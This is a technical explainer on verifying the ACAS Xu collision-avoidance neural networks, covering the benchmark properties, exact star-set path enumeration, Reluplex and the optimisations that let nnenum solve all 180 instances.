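# Exact path enumeration and interval-based overapproximation for verifying ReLU networks on the ACAS Xu benchmarks

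## What are the ACAS Xu benchmarks, and what does verifying one involve?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft and advises one of them to turn left, turn right or carry on. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to do this job, and these networks are now also used to test verifiers. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given region, or to find an input that breaks it. The ACAS Xu benchmarks consist of 186 verification problems, each pairing one network with one of ten rules.

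Two approaches to answering these questions are path enumeration and interval-based overapproximation. Path enumeration, used by NNV and nnenum, follows every linear piece of the network exactly. Interval-based overapproximation, used by ReluVal and Neurify, quickly computes an outer bound on the network's possible outputs, then splits the problem wherever that bound is too loose to give an answer. Which approach works better depends largely on the question.

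### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Its engineers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which actions have uncertain results with known probabilities and costs. They solved the model in advance and stored the expected cost of each advisory at each point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point, looks up the costs and issues the advisory with the lowest one.

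Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle θ to it, its heading ψ relative to one's own, the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

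Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, count 10 grid values for τ, 41 for ρ, 39 for each angle and 12 for each speed, or nearly 90 million situations. Each of the five previous advisories has its own table, with five costs per situation, so the tables together hold about 2.2 billion numbers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, say the tables require over 2 GB of memory and report concern about fitting them on certified avionics hardware.

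To replace the table, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and produces a score for each of the five advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, just as the one with the lowest cost was in the table. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each of these neurons takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, so all 45 have about 600,000. At four bytes each, these occupy 2.4 MB, consistent with the "less than 3MB" reported by Katz and colleagues.

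Later results are listed by network, using labels of the form Nx,y. The first index gives the previous advisory, with 1 for clear of conflict, 2 for weak left, 3 for weak right, 4 for strong left and 5 for strong right. The second index runs from 1 to 9 and gives τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, with values of 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. For example, N4,2 is the network used when the previous advisory was strong left and the aircraft are one second from losing vertical separation.

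The networks compress the original tables by a factor of several hundred and don't reproduce them exactly. Boniol and colleagues compared only five of the 45 networks with the tables, at each grid point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the points where the table advises clear of conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of those where it advises a turn. The comparison is in a preprint, but the gap appears in all five networks. The networks also take real-valued inputs, so they give answers between the grid points, where the tables have no entries to compare with. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that no finite number of tests can rule out a bad answer somewhere in a continuous input space.

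### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the benchmarks. Each specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the network's scores must meet everywhere in that region. These properties are narrower than requiring the network to match the table, which the benchmarks do not test. Most comparisons use the first four properties.

| | Properties 1 and 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
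|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | distant, much slower intruder | intruder straight ahead, approaching | intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly |
| ρ (feet) | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| θ (radians) | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ (radians) | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | 3.10 to 3.141592 | 0 |
| v_own (feet per second) | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
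| v_int (feet per second) | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 | 700 to 800 |
| Rule for the clear-of-conflict score | 1: at most 1500; 2: not the highest of the five | not the lowest of the five | not the lowest of the five |

Katz and colleagues leave some of these ranges open at one end, such as ρ ≥ 55,947.691. The missing bounds come from property 7, whose region *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes as the entire input space.

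Property 3 forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on from about a quarter of a nautical mile away. Property 2 requires that clear of conflict never be the worst option when a slow intruder is more than nine nautical miles away. Property 1 covers the same region but caps the raw score for clear of conflict at 1500, which is an odd requirement because one score alone does not determine which advisory the network selects.

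The input region for properties 1 and 2 has about 8,000 times the volume of the region for property 3. Properties 1 and 2 allow both angles to range over the full circle, while property 3 restricts them to narrow intervals. Property 4 fixes ψ at 0, so only four of its inputs vary.

The other six properties each concern a single network:

- Property 5 (N1,1): if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right.
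- Property 6 (N1,1): if the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict. The region comes in two separate boxes, one with the intruder to the left and one with it to the right.
- Property 7 (N1,9): with a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn.
- Property 8 (N2,9): with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of weak left, the network advises either weak left again or clear of conflict.
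- Property 9 (N3,3): a nearby intruder makes the network advise strong left, even if the previous advisory was weak right.
- Property 10 (N4,5): for a far-away intruder, the advisory is clear of conflict.

An instance is one network paired with one property. Katz and colleagues ran 171 instances, leaving nine networks out of property 2 and three out of each of properties 3 and 4. In later work they checked the first four properties on all 45 networks, as did other researchers. Bak and colleagues concentrate on these 180 instances. Properties 5 to 10 add one each, for the total of 186 in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the report of an annual contest between verifiers. The organisers allowed 116 seconds per instance to fit the whole set into six hours. The 2026 contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The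 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still used the set, under the name acasxu_2023.

An instance is safe if no input in the region breaks the property, and unsafe otherwise. In Bak and colleagues' results, 135 of the 180 instances are safe and 45 are unsafe. Property 1 holds on every network, property 2 fails on 39, and properties 3 and 4 fail on three each.

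An "unsafe" result means that a network violates the property being tested, so the 45 unsafe results should not be read as midair collisions. The three networks that violate properties 3 and 4 are N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9, which Katz and colleagues had left out. These networks handle encounters at least 60 seconds before loss of vertical separation, so clear of conflict is presumably reasonable advice. Katz and colleagues attribute the property 2 violations to a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and report that this was later judged acceptable. But that bias can't explain all 39 violations, because five are in networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict, where it should make a violation less likely. Property 8 revealed a genuine fault, an input on which N2,9 contradicts the lookup table. Katz and colleagues planned to fix it by retraining.

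### The verification problem

Write N for the function that a network computes. It works layer by layer: starting from the input y₀, each hidden layer computes

yᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the layer's matrix of weights, bᵢ its vector of constants, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer does the same without the ReLU. A property supplies an input set I and an unsafe set U, the set of outputs that would break the rule. The range of the network over I is the set of outputs that it can really produce:

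Range(N, I) = { N(x) : x ∈ I }

The verification problem is to decide whether Range(N, I) ∩ U is empty. If it is, the instance is safe. Otherwise, some x in I has N(x) in U and is a counterexample.

I and U must be sets that linear inequalities can describe, and for ACAS Xu they are. I is a box, or two boxes for property 6. For property 1, U is the set of outputs whose clear-of-conflict score exceeds 1500, which is a single inequality. For property 3, U is the set of outputs whose clear-of-conflict score is at most each of the other four scores, so four inequalities must hold together. Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score, so it is violated if any of the other four scores is lower. U is therefore a union of four pieces, which a verifier can check one at a time. A verifier's input file describes the violation, and the property holds when the verifier shows that this description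 has no solution.

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe instance safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Random testing can find real counterexamples, but it is not complete because it would run forever on a safe instance without reaching a verdict. Exact methods are in principle both sound and complete because they cover every case. A method that uses outer bounds is sound as long as those bounds contain every possible output, but to be complete it must also split the problem into smaller and smaller parts.

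### Why it is hard

The difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. Once each one is fixed as either on (passing its input through) or off (producing zero), the network computes a single affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. Checking whether that function can reach U from the part of I that produces this combination is then a linear program (optimising a linear function under linear constraints), which computers solve quickly. But 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most of these never occur for any input in I. Those that do are the paths of path enumeration, and Bak and colleagues point out that in practice there are often far fewer of them than this upper bound.

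There is no known way around this in general. Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, which places it in a large class of problems for which nobody has an algorithm that is fast in every case. One half of the proof is easy: to check a proposed counterexample, run it through the network and look at the output. The other half translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three true-or-false conditions hold, and the task is to satisfy all the clauses at once. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression

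1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does, and it takes one ReLU to compute. "Not x" is just 1 − x. Add up the results for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n exactly when the formula has a solution.

However, a network's inputs are real numbers, and an input of 0.4 is neither true nor false. Two extra ReLUs per input fix this by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for some small ε. The result is zero across the middle of the range from 0 to 1 and reaches ε/2 only very close to the ends, so requiring it to be at least ε/2 forces each input to be nearly 0 or nearly 1. The argument then works with a slightly looser requirement on the sum. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, which nobody expects to be possible.

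This concerns the worst case and does not imply that any particular ACAS Xu instance is slow to verify. But it does mean that no proof of good general performance is available, so Bak and colleagues conclude that improvements have to be judged by running them on benchmarks.

### Reluplex, the starting point

Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, was the first verifier to make progress on these networks. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time. If the same ReLU has needed repair five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. It also tightens the bounds on all variables as it runs, which often shows that a ReLU can only be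 on or only be off. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, all the rest were settled.

In theory, Reluplex is sound and complete, because in the worst case it can split on every ReLU and solve a linear program for each combination. The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors weaken this guarantee. Reluplex was also a large improvement over the other solvers tested. On eight easy test problems, with four hours for each, it solved all eight. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and each of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved at most two.

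Reluplex was still slow. Property 4 took an average of five minutes per network, and property 3 took about eleven. Property 1 took more than two and a half hours on average for each of the 41 networks on which Reluplex proved it, and property 6 took 50 hours. Five of the 171 instances timed out, four on property 1 and one on property 7. Bak and colleagues describe the original times as ranging "from seconds to days", with some instances unsolved. Later verifiers set out to improve on these results.

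### An example with two neurons

A network with 300 ReLUs is too big to follow by hand, but one with two is enough to show what each method does. Take inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

I is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The property to verify is y ≤ 2.5, so U is the set of all y greater than 2.5.

Two ReLUs allow four combinations of on and off, and all four occur here. Each combination covers a quarter of the square, and the square's two diagonals are the boundaries.

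| h₁ | h₂ | Where in the square | Output | Values of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, for example, the two sums add up to (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Here x₁ runs from 0 at the centre of the square to 1 at its right-hand edge, so the output rises from 0 to 2. The output is no larger anywhere else in the square, so Range(N, I) = [0, 2]. This range does not overlap U, so the instance is safe, with a margin of 0.5 between the largest output the network can produce and the smallest that would break the rule.

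## How does exact path enumeration verify a network?

Path enumeration runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once instead of a single point, processing one neuron at a time. Wherever a ReLU would be on for some inputs in the set and off for others, the algorithm splits the set in two and follows both pieces. Each final piece has followed a single path through the network, so a linear program can check whether it intersects the unsafe set.

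*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version of exact path enumeration that NNV uses. Bak and colleagues restated it and built nnenum on it.

### One neuron at a time

The algorithm starts each layer by applying the weights and constants to the whole set. Every point in the set now lists the 50 values that are about to enter the layer's ReLUs. The algorithm then goes through the neurons in order. For neuron n, it finds out which signs coordinate n can have over the set, and acts accordingly:

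- If the coordinate is never negative, the ReLU is on for the whole set, and the set stays as it is.
- If the coordinate is never positive, the ReLU is off for the whole set, and the coordinate becomes zero at every point.
- If the coordinate can have either sign, the neuron is unstable. The algorithm cuts the set along the plane where the coordinate equals zero, leaves the "on" piece alone and sets the coordinate to zero throughout the "off" piece.

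Bak and colleagues' version keeps a waiting list of sets, each stored with the layer and neuron to process next. The algorithm takes an entry off the list, advances it by one neuron and puts the result back, or two results if the set was split. Once a set has passed the last layer, the algorithm tests whether it overlaps the unsafe set U. If it does, the instance is unsafe and the search ends. If the list empties before any overlap is found, the instance is safe.

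Tran and colleagues' original version passes all the sets through each layer together and computes every output set before comparing any of them with U. On average, about 95% of the running time went to computing the output sets rather than comparing them.

### Why it is sound and complete

At every stage, the sets together contain exactly the values that inputs from I can produce at that point in the network. This is true at the start, when the only set is I itself. Applying a layer's weights keeps it true because every point moves to where the network would send it. The ReLU step also keeps it true. Cutting a set loses no points, since the two pieces cover the original, and on each piece the algorithm does what the ReLU does, either passing the input through or returning zero. In Bak and colleagues' version, the points on the cut belong to both pieces, which is harmless because the output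 there is zero in both.

The union of the final sets is therefore Range(N, I), the exact set of outputs. Tran and colleagues conclude that the network is safe if and only if none of the final sets overlaps U. The method is sound because the sets cover every possible output. It also raises no false alarms, since the sets contain no impossible outputs and any overlap with U is a real violation.

To be complete, the method must also finish. It does, because each step moves a set further through the network and each neuron can at most double the number of sets, so there are only finitely many steps. All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but NNV and nnenum both use numerical solvers, which round.

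### Star sets

To run this algorithm, a verifier needs a way of storing sets that makes every step exact and cheap. Tran and colleagues use star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix G and a polytope P, and represents the points

S = { c + Gα : α ∈ P }

The columns of G are called generators. P is a list of linear inequalities on α, a vector with one entry per generator. For the input set, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P is I, so α is the network's input, and it keeps that meaning throughout. As the set advances through the network, c and G change to give the current position of each input, and P gains inequalities that limit α to the inputs that took this path.

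**Affine maps.** Sending every point x to Ax + b turns the star set (c, G, P) into

(Ac + b, AG, P)

This takes two matrix multiplications and an addition, and P does not change. Setting coordinate n to zero is also an affine map, where A is the identity matrix with its nth diagonal entry replaced by zero and b is zero.

**Adding a half-space constraint.** To keep only the points with d·x ≤ e, substitute c + Gα for x. The condition becomes

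(dG)α ≤ e − d·c

which is one more inequality on α. The algorithm adds it to P and leaves c and G alone. Each split uses this formula twice, once for each side of the cut.

**Optimising.** To find the largest value of v·x over the set, write it as

v·x = v·c + (vG)α

The first term is constant, so the task is to maximise (vG)α over P, which is a linear program. If α\* is the solution, the maximum over the set occurs at c + Gα\*. Choosing v to pick out coordinate n gives that coordinate's largest value, and −v gives its smallest. These two values determine which signs the neuron's input can have.

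For the final test, the algorithm converts each inequality that defines U into an inequality on α, adds it to P, and uses a linear program to check whether any α remains. Any that remains is a counterexample, because α is the network's input.

For ACAS Xu these linear programs are small. The networks have five inputs, so α has five entries even in layers of 50 neurons. The input box takes ten inequalities and each split adds one, so after 300 neurons P has at most 310 inequalities. The unsafe set for property 3 adds four more. Each program is easy to solve, and the running time comes from solving so many of them.

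Star sets can also be used to find every counterexample. After the final test, each nonempty P contains all the inputs on its path that break the property, and the union of these polytopes is the complete set of violations. Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on N2,8, using property 4's input region and a rule they designed for the network to break. The network had 421 output sets, of which 60 reached the unsafe region. Building the complete set of counterexamples from them took about one second. Random testing can often find one counterexample, but it can't determine the full set.

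### The trouble with polytopes and zonotopes

A polytope is a bounded set described by linear inequalities, so it can be stored directly as a list of those inequalities, or half-spaces, without a centre and a matrix. An earlier verifier did this. Cutting a set is then easy, since a cut just adds an inequality, but there is no known efficient way to apply a general affine map to a list of half-spaces in high dimensions. The map is simple to apply if it is invertible, but a layer that takes five inputs to 50 neurons isn't, and neither is setting a coordinate to zero.

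The usual workaround is to convert the polytope into a list of its corners, move the corners, and convert back. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, point out that both conversions are computational geometry problems that require heavy computation. A list of corners can also be far longer than a list of half-spaces. For example, a 50-dimensional cube has 100 half-spaces and 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) corners. A star set avoids the conversion because its inequalities stay in the input space, and G maps points from there to their new positions.

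Tran and colleagues ran both versions on 17 ACAS Xu instances, with 90 processor cores each. The polytope version failed to finish seven of them within an hour. The star-set version finished all 17 and was 36 to 80 times faster on the ten that both completed.

Its advantage over Reluplex is harder to judge because Reluplex does not run in parallel. Tran and colleagues report an average speed-up of 18.9 times, but on N2,8 with a single core, star sets took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a fairer comparison, using four cores and an improved version of the method that solves fewer linear programs. Over all 45 networks, this version was 20.7 times faster than Reluplex on property 3 and 25.3 times faster on property 4, which is more than four cores alone can account for.

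Zonotopes fail for a different reason. A zonotope is a star set in which P is always the box [−1, 1]ᵖ, where p is the number of generators. Affine maps work in the same way, and optimising is even easier, because each generator can be dealt with separately. The largest value of v·x is

v·c + |v·g₁| + … + |v·gₚ|

where g₁ to gₚ are the generators, and no linear program is necessary. But there is nowhere to put an extra constraint. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and a set usually loses that symmetry when it is cut. Cutting a square along its diagonal gives two triangles, and no zonotope is a triangle. A verifier that uses only zonotopes therefore has to keep a larger set that contains the triangle, and the method is no longer exact. Zonotopes can still help as a quick first check on a neuron's sign, which is how nnenum uses them.

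*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which are exact because they have additional generators whose coefficients can take only two values. One hybrid zonotope can represent both sides of a ReLU, and its description grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons instead of doubling with each one. However, testing it against U is a mixed-integer problem, so the solver has to search through the on/off choices at that stage.

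### The two-neuron example

The small network from earlier has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂. The property is that y ≤ 2.5 for all inputs (x₁, x₂) in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

The algorithm starts with c = (0, 0), G equal to the identity matrix, and P equal to the square. The first layer has no constants, so c stays at zero. The layer's weights change the rows of G to (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the value entering the first ReLU is α₁ + α₂. The algorithm solves two linear programs to find that this value ranges from −2 to 2, so it splits the set. One piece gains the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and the other gains α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. In the second piece, the first row of G becomes (0, 0).

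Each piece is now a triangle. The value entering the second ReLU is α₁ − α₂, and the algorithm has to find its range over each triangle separately. The first triangle has corners (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the value is 0, 2 and −2. Since the value can have either sign, this triangle splits again. The other triangle also splits, which leaves four sets. The output layer adds the two rows of G to give y.

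| h₁, h₂ | Inequalities added to P | Rows of G after the ReLUs | y | Largest y | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2α₁ | 2 | (1, 0) |
| on, off | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (1, 1), (0, 0) | α₁ + α₂ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| off, on | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1) | α₁ − α₂ | 2 | (1, −1) |
| off, off | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | everywhere |

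The output y is at most 2 on all four paths, so y ≤ 2.5 holds. The proof takes ten linear programs: two for the first neuron, two for the second neuron on each triangle, and one for each of the four final sets.

A wider margin does not reduce the work of path enumeration. If the property were y ≤ 5, the margin would be 3 instead of 0.5, but the algorithm would still make the same splits, visit the same four paths and solve the same number of linear programs, because it uses the bound in the property only in the final test.

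The same thing happens on the real networks. Properties 1 and 2 have the same input region but different rules, and six networks satisfy both. In Bak and colleagues' results for their fully optimised version, the times for the two properties differ by at most about a second on each of the six. N1,1 took 10 seconds for each property, and N4,2 took 124 seconds for property 1 and 125 for property 2.

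On unsafe instances, by contrast, the search can stop early. If the property were y ≤ 1.5, the first path in the table would violate it at the input (1, 0), and the algorithm could skip the other three. The time saved depends on how soon the algorithm reaches a path with a violation.

### How many paths there are

Since each neuron can at most double the number of sets, a network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ paths, or 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. The real counts are far smaller. For property 9 on N3,3, NNV and nnenum both reported 338,600 paths, which is reassuring because they are separate programs and exact methods should agree. For property 2 on N4,2, Bak and colleagues counted 484,555, slightly fewer than the 2¹⁹ paths that 19 ReLUs would produce if they could switch on and off independently. Counts vary widely with the size of the input region and how the network's ReLUs divide it. On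 property 7, which covers the entire input space, nnenum went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

The algorithm splits a set only when both signs are possible, so it never processes sign combinations that don't occur. Every set on the waiting list contains at least one actual input and leads to at least one actual path. The number of steps is therefore at most the number of paths times the number of neurons, not counting the bookkeeping between layers.

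Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, treat a network as a program in which every ReLU is an "if" statement, and list the paths the program can take. On a network with 19 ReLUs, they first tried listing all 524,288 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs and then checking each one, but this had not finished after five days. When they instead discarded impossible combinations after each layer, it took five hours, or 50 minutes in parallel. In their tests, only about 1% of combinations were possible.

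They also point out that the list of paths depends only on the network and the input region, so a verifier can save it and reuse it for several properties. A single list could serve both property 1 and property 2, for example. On a network with 38 ReLUs, Böing and colleagues needed 15 hours to list the paths and then under six minutes to check one property. MathSAT, a general-purpose logic solver, took 43 minutes to check the same property from scratch. At those speeds, reusing the list would save time only after about 24 properties.

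### Other exact methods

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) still lists star sets as NNV's sound and complete method, alongside faster approximate ones. Other exact methods find the same linear pieces without splitting star sets.

Yang and colleagues record each polytope's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and which of these contain which others. Their method tests whether a neuron splits the polytope by checking for corners on both sides of the cut, which doesn't require a linear program. They report that it is faster than Reluplex, Reluplex's successor Marabou, and NNV. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, also work from the corners and report good results on ACAS Xu. Tracking corners is more practical for ACAS Xu than for an image classifier, because ACAS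 Xu networks have only five inputs and a five-dimensional box has 32 corners.

Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from a single point instead of the whole input set. Their algorithm finds the linear region containing that point, uses linear programs to identify which of its boundaries lead to neighbouring regions, and moves outwards until it has visited every region. It can check the property in each region it reaches, so it can stop at any time, whereas a method that propagates the whole set layer by layer has no finished regions to check until the last layer.

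## What made path enumeration fast enough for all 180 instances?

On a safe instance, an exact verifier has to follow every path, so it can save time only by doing less work on each one. Bak and colleagues found several ways to do this while building nnenum. They tested each change on the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, using a laptop with six processor cores and a ten-minute limit per instance. Their simplest version solved 90 instances, the same 90 that NNV solved on that laptop, and their final version solved all 180.

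Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, describes speeding up nnenum as a search for bottlenecks. At first, nnenum spent most of its time making unnecessary copies of sets. Once these were removed, it spent most of its time solving the linear programs that find the range of each neuron's input, so most of the later changes avoid solving them. A faster solver would also help. nnenum used the free solver GLPK, and its developers added the commercial solver Gurobi as an option for *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. But Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, expect more from solving fewer programs than from solving each one faster, because linear programming is already so well studied.

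The table shows how many instances each version solved and how many seconds it took on three of them. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, with two exceptions. One of the zonotope rows leaves out the tracked point, and the two ways of shrinking the box are alternatives to each other.

| Version | Instances solved | Property 3, N1,1 (safe) | Property 1, N1,1 (safe) | Property 2, N2,7 (unsafe) |
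|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 561 | over 600 | over 600 |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 526 | over 600 | 506 |
| Bounds instead of set copies | 131 | 232 | 399 | 250 |
| Tracked point | 147 | 116 | 166 | 85 |
| Zonotope check, no tracked point | 131 | 125 | 359 | 256 |
| Zonotope check and tracked point | 147 | 80 | 159 | 96 |
| Bounds for a whole layer at once | 152 | 58 | 129 | 78 |
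| Box shrunk with linear programs | 157 | 103 | 65 | 43 |
| Box shrunk by geometry | 166 | 58 | 50 | 30 |
| 12 parallel threads | 180 | 12 | 10 | 0.9 |

Bak and colleagues chose their final settings using these same instances and acknowledge a risk of overfitting to the benchmarks. They expect the results to carry over to other control networks of similar size and with a similar number of inputs.

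### Depth-first search

The algorithm can process the sets on its waiting list in any order. Tran and colleagues worked layer by layer, which is close to breadth-first search, where the next set is always the one furthest from the output. Depth-first search always takes the set closest to the output, so it follows one path to the end, then goes back to the most recent split and follows the other side.

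The search order makes little difference on a safe instance. Property 3 on N1,1 took 561 seconds breadth-first and 526 depth-first. On an unsafe instance, depth-first search can be much faster because it can find a violation on an early path and stop, while breadth-first search has to push all the sets through the earlier layers before it can test any output. All 34 extra instances that depth-first search solved are violations of property 2. On property 3 with N1,7, which is also unsafe, the time fell from 8 seconds to 0.7, including about 0.6 seconds for Python to start.

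Depth-first search also needs much less memory than breadth-first search. Each split on the current path leaves one set to process later, so for an ACAS Xu network it never stores more than about 300 sets. Breadth-first search stores all the sets at once, and there can be hundreds of thousands of them.

Depth-first search also leaves a partial result if a run is stopped early, as does the exact tool in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022). RPM moves from each piece to a neighbouring one, whereas nnenum doesn't track which pieces are neighbours.

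The order of the search can affect which counterexample the verifier finds, but not the verdict, because both orders work through the same sets.

### Fewer linear programs per neuron

Bak and colleagues' baseline used two linear programs to find out which signs a neuron's input xₙ could have. It made two copies of the star set, added xₙ ≥ 0 to one and xₙ ≤ 0 to the other, and solved a linear program on each to check whether any points were left.

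The alternative is to compute the minimum and maximum of xₙ over the set without changing it. This also takes two linear programs, and it computes more than the algorithm needs, since only the signs matter. But it avoids the copying, and the time for property 3 on N1,1 fell from 526 seconds to 232. The two methods always agree, because the set contains a point with xₙ ≤ 0 exactly when the minimum of xₙ is at most zero. Tran and colleagues had already computed ranges this way but had not measured how much time it saved.

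The verifier can usually skip one of the two linear programs if it already has a point in the set. If xₙ is positive at that point, the verifier only has to minimize xₙ to check whether it can also be negative. If xₙ is negative there, the verifier maximizes it instead. Both programs are necessary only if xₙ is exactly zero at that point.

nnenum therefore keeps a concrete point with every set. It starts with a point in the input region and applies the same weights, constants and ReLUs to it as to the set, which amounts to running the network on one ordinary input. When a set splits, the tracked point belongs to one of the pieces. The other piece gets the point that the linear program has just found, which lies on the other side of the cut.

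For example, the inputs α₁ and α₂ of the earlier two-neuron network lie in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The tracked point is (0.5, 0.2), because the centre would give zero at both neurons.

- **First ReLU:** the value entering it is α₁ + α₂, which is 0.7 at the tracked point. One linear program finds a minimum of −2 at (−1, −1), so the set splits. The "on" piece keeps (0.5, 0.2) and the "off" piece gets (−1, −1).
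- **Second ReLU, "on" piece:** the value is α₁ − α₂, which is 0.3 at the tracked point. One linear program finds a minimum of −2, so this piece splits.
- **Second ReLU, "off" piece:** the value at (−1, −1) is zero, which doesn't settle either sign. The algorithm needs two linear programs, and this piece also splits.

Finding the signs now takes four linear programs instead of six. With the four final tests against the unsafe set, the whole proof takes eight instead of ten.

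Tracking the point halved the time on property 3 with N1,1 from 232 seconds to 116, as expected from solving one linear program per neuron instead of two. It also raised the number of solved instances from 131 to 147. It can't change the verdict, because it replaces a linear program only when the point already proves the answer.

### A zonotope check before any linear program

Most neurons don't split the set. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues counted the linear programs needed to find the neurons' ranges on seven instances of properties 3 and 4. For property 3 on N1,6, it took 91,762 linear programs when no quicker check was used. Only 1,886 of these involved neurons that could have either sign, and the other 98% confirmed that there was nothing to split.

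A zonotope can often confirm this without a linear program. nnenum stores one alongside each star set, large enough to contain it. The formula for a zonotope's largest value in a direction v comes from writing out v·x for a point x = c + Gα:

v·x = v·c + α₁(v·g₁) + … + αₚ(v·gₚ)

where g₁ to gₚ are the generators. Each αᵢ can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the others are, so each term can be maximised separately. If v·gᵢ is positive, the best choice is αᵢ = 1. If it is negative, the best choice is αᵢ = −1. Either way the term contributes |v·gᵢ|, and so

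max v·x = v·c + Σ|v·gᵢ|

min v·x = v·c − Σ|v·gᵢ|

When v is the nth unit vector, v·c is the nth entry of the centre, and the v·gᵢ are the entries in the nth row of G. For an ACAS Xu network, that row has five entries. Adding the sum of their absolute values to the centre's entry gives neuron n's upper bound, and subtracting it gives the lower bound.

Suppose the two-neuron network had another first-layer neuron with input α₁ + α₂ + 3. The centre's entry is 3 and the generators' entries are both 1, so the zonotope gives a range of 1 to 5. The ReLU is therefore on for the whole set, and the algorithm doesn't need to solve a linear program. If the input were α₁ + α₂ + 1 instead, the range would be −1 to 3. The sign would be undecided, so the algorithm would return to the star set and use the tracked point and a linear program as before.

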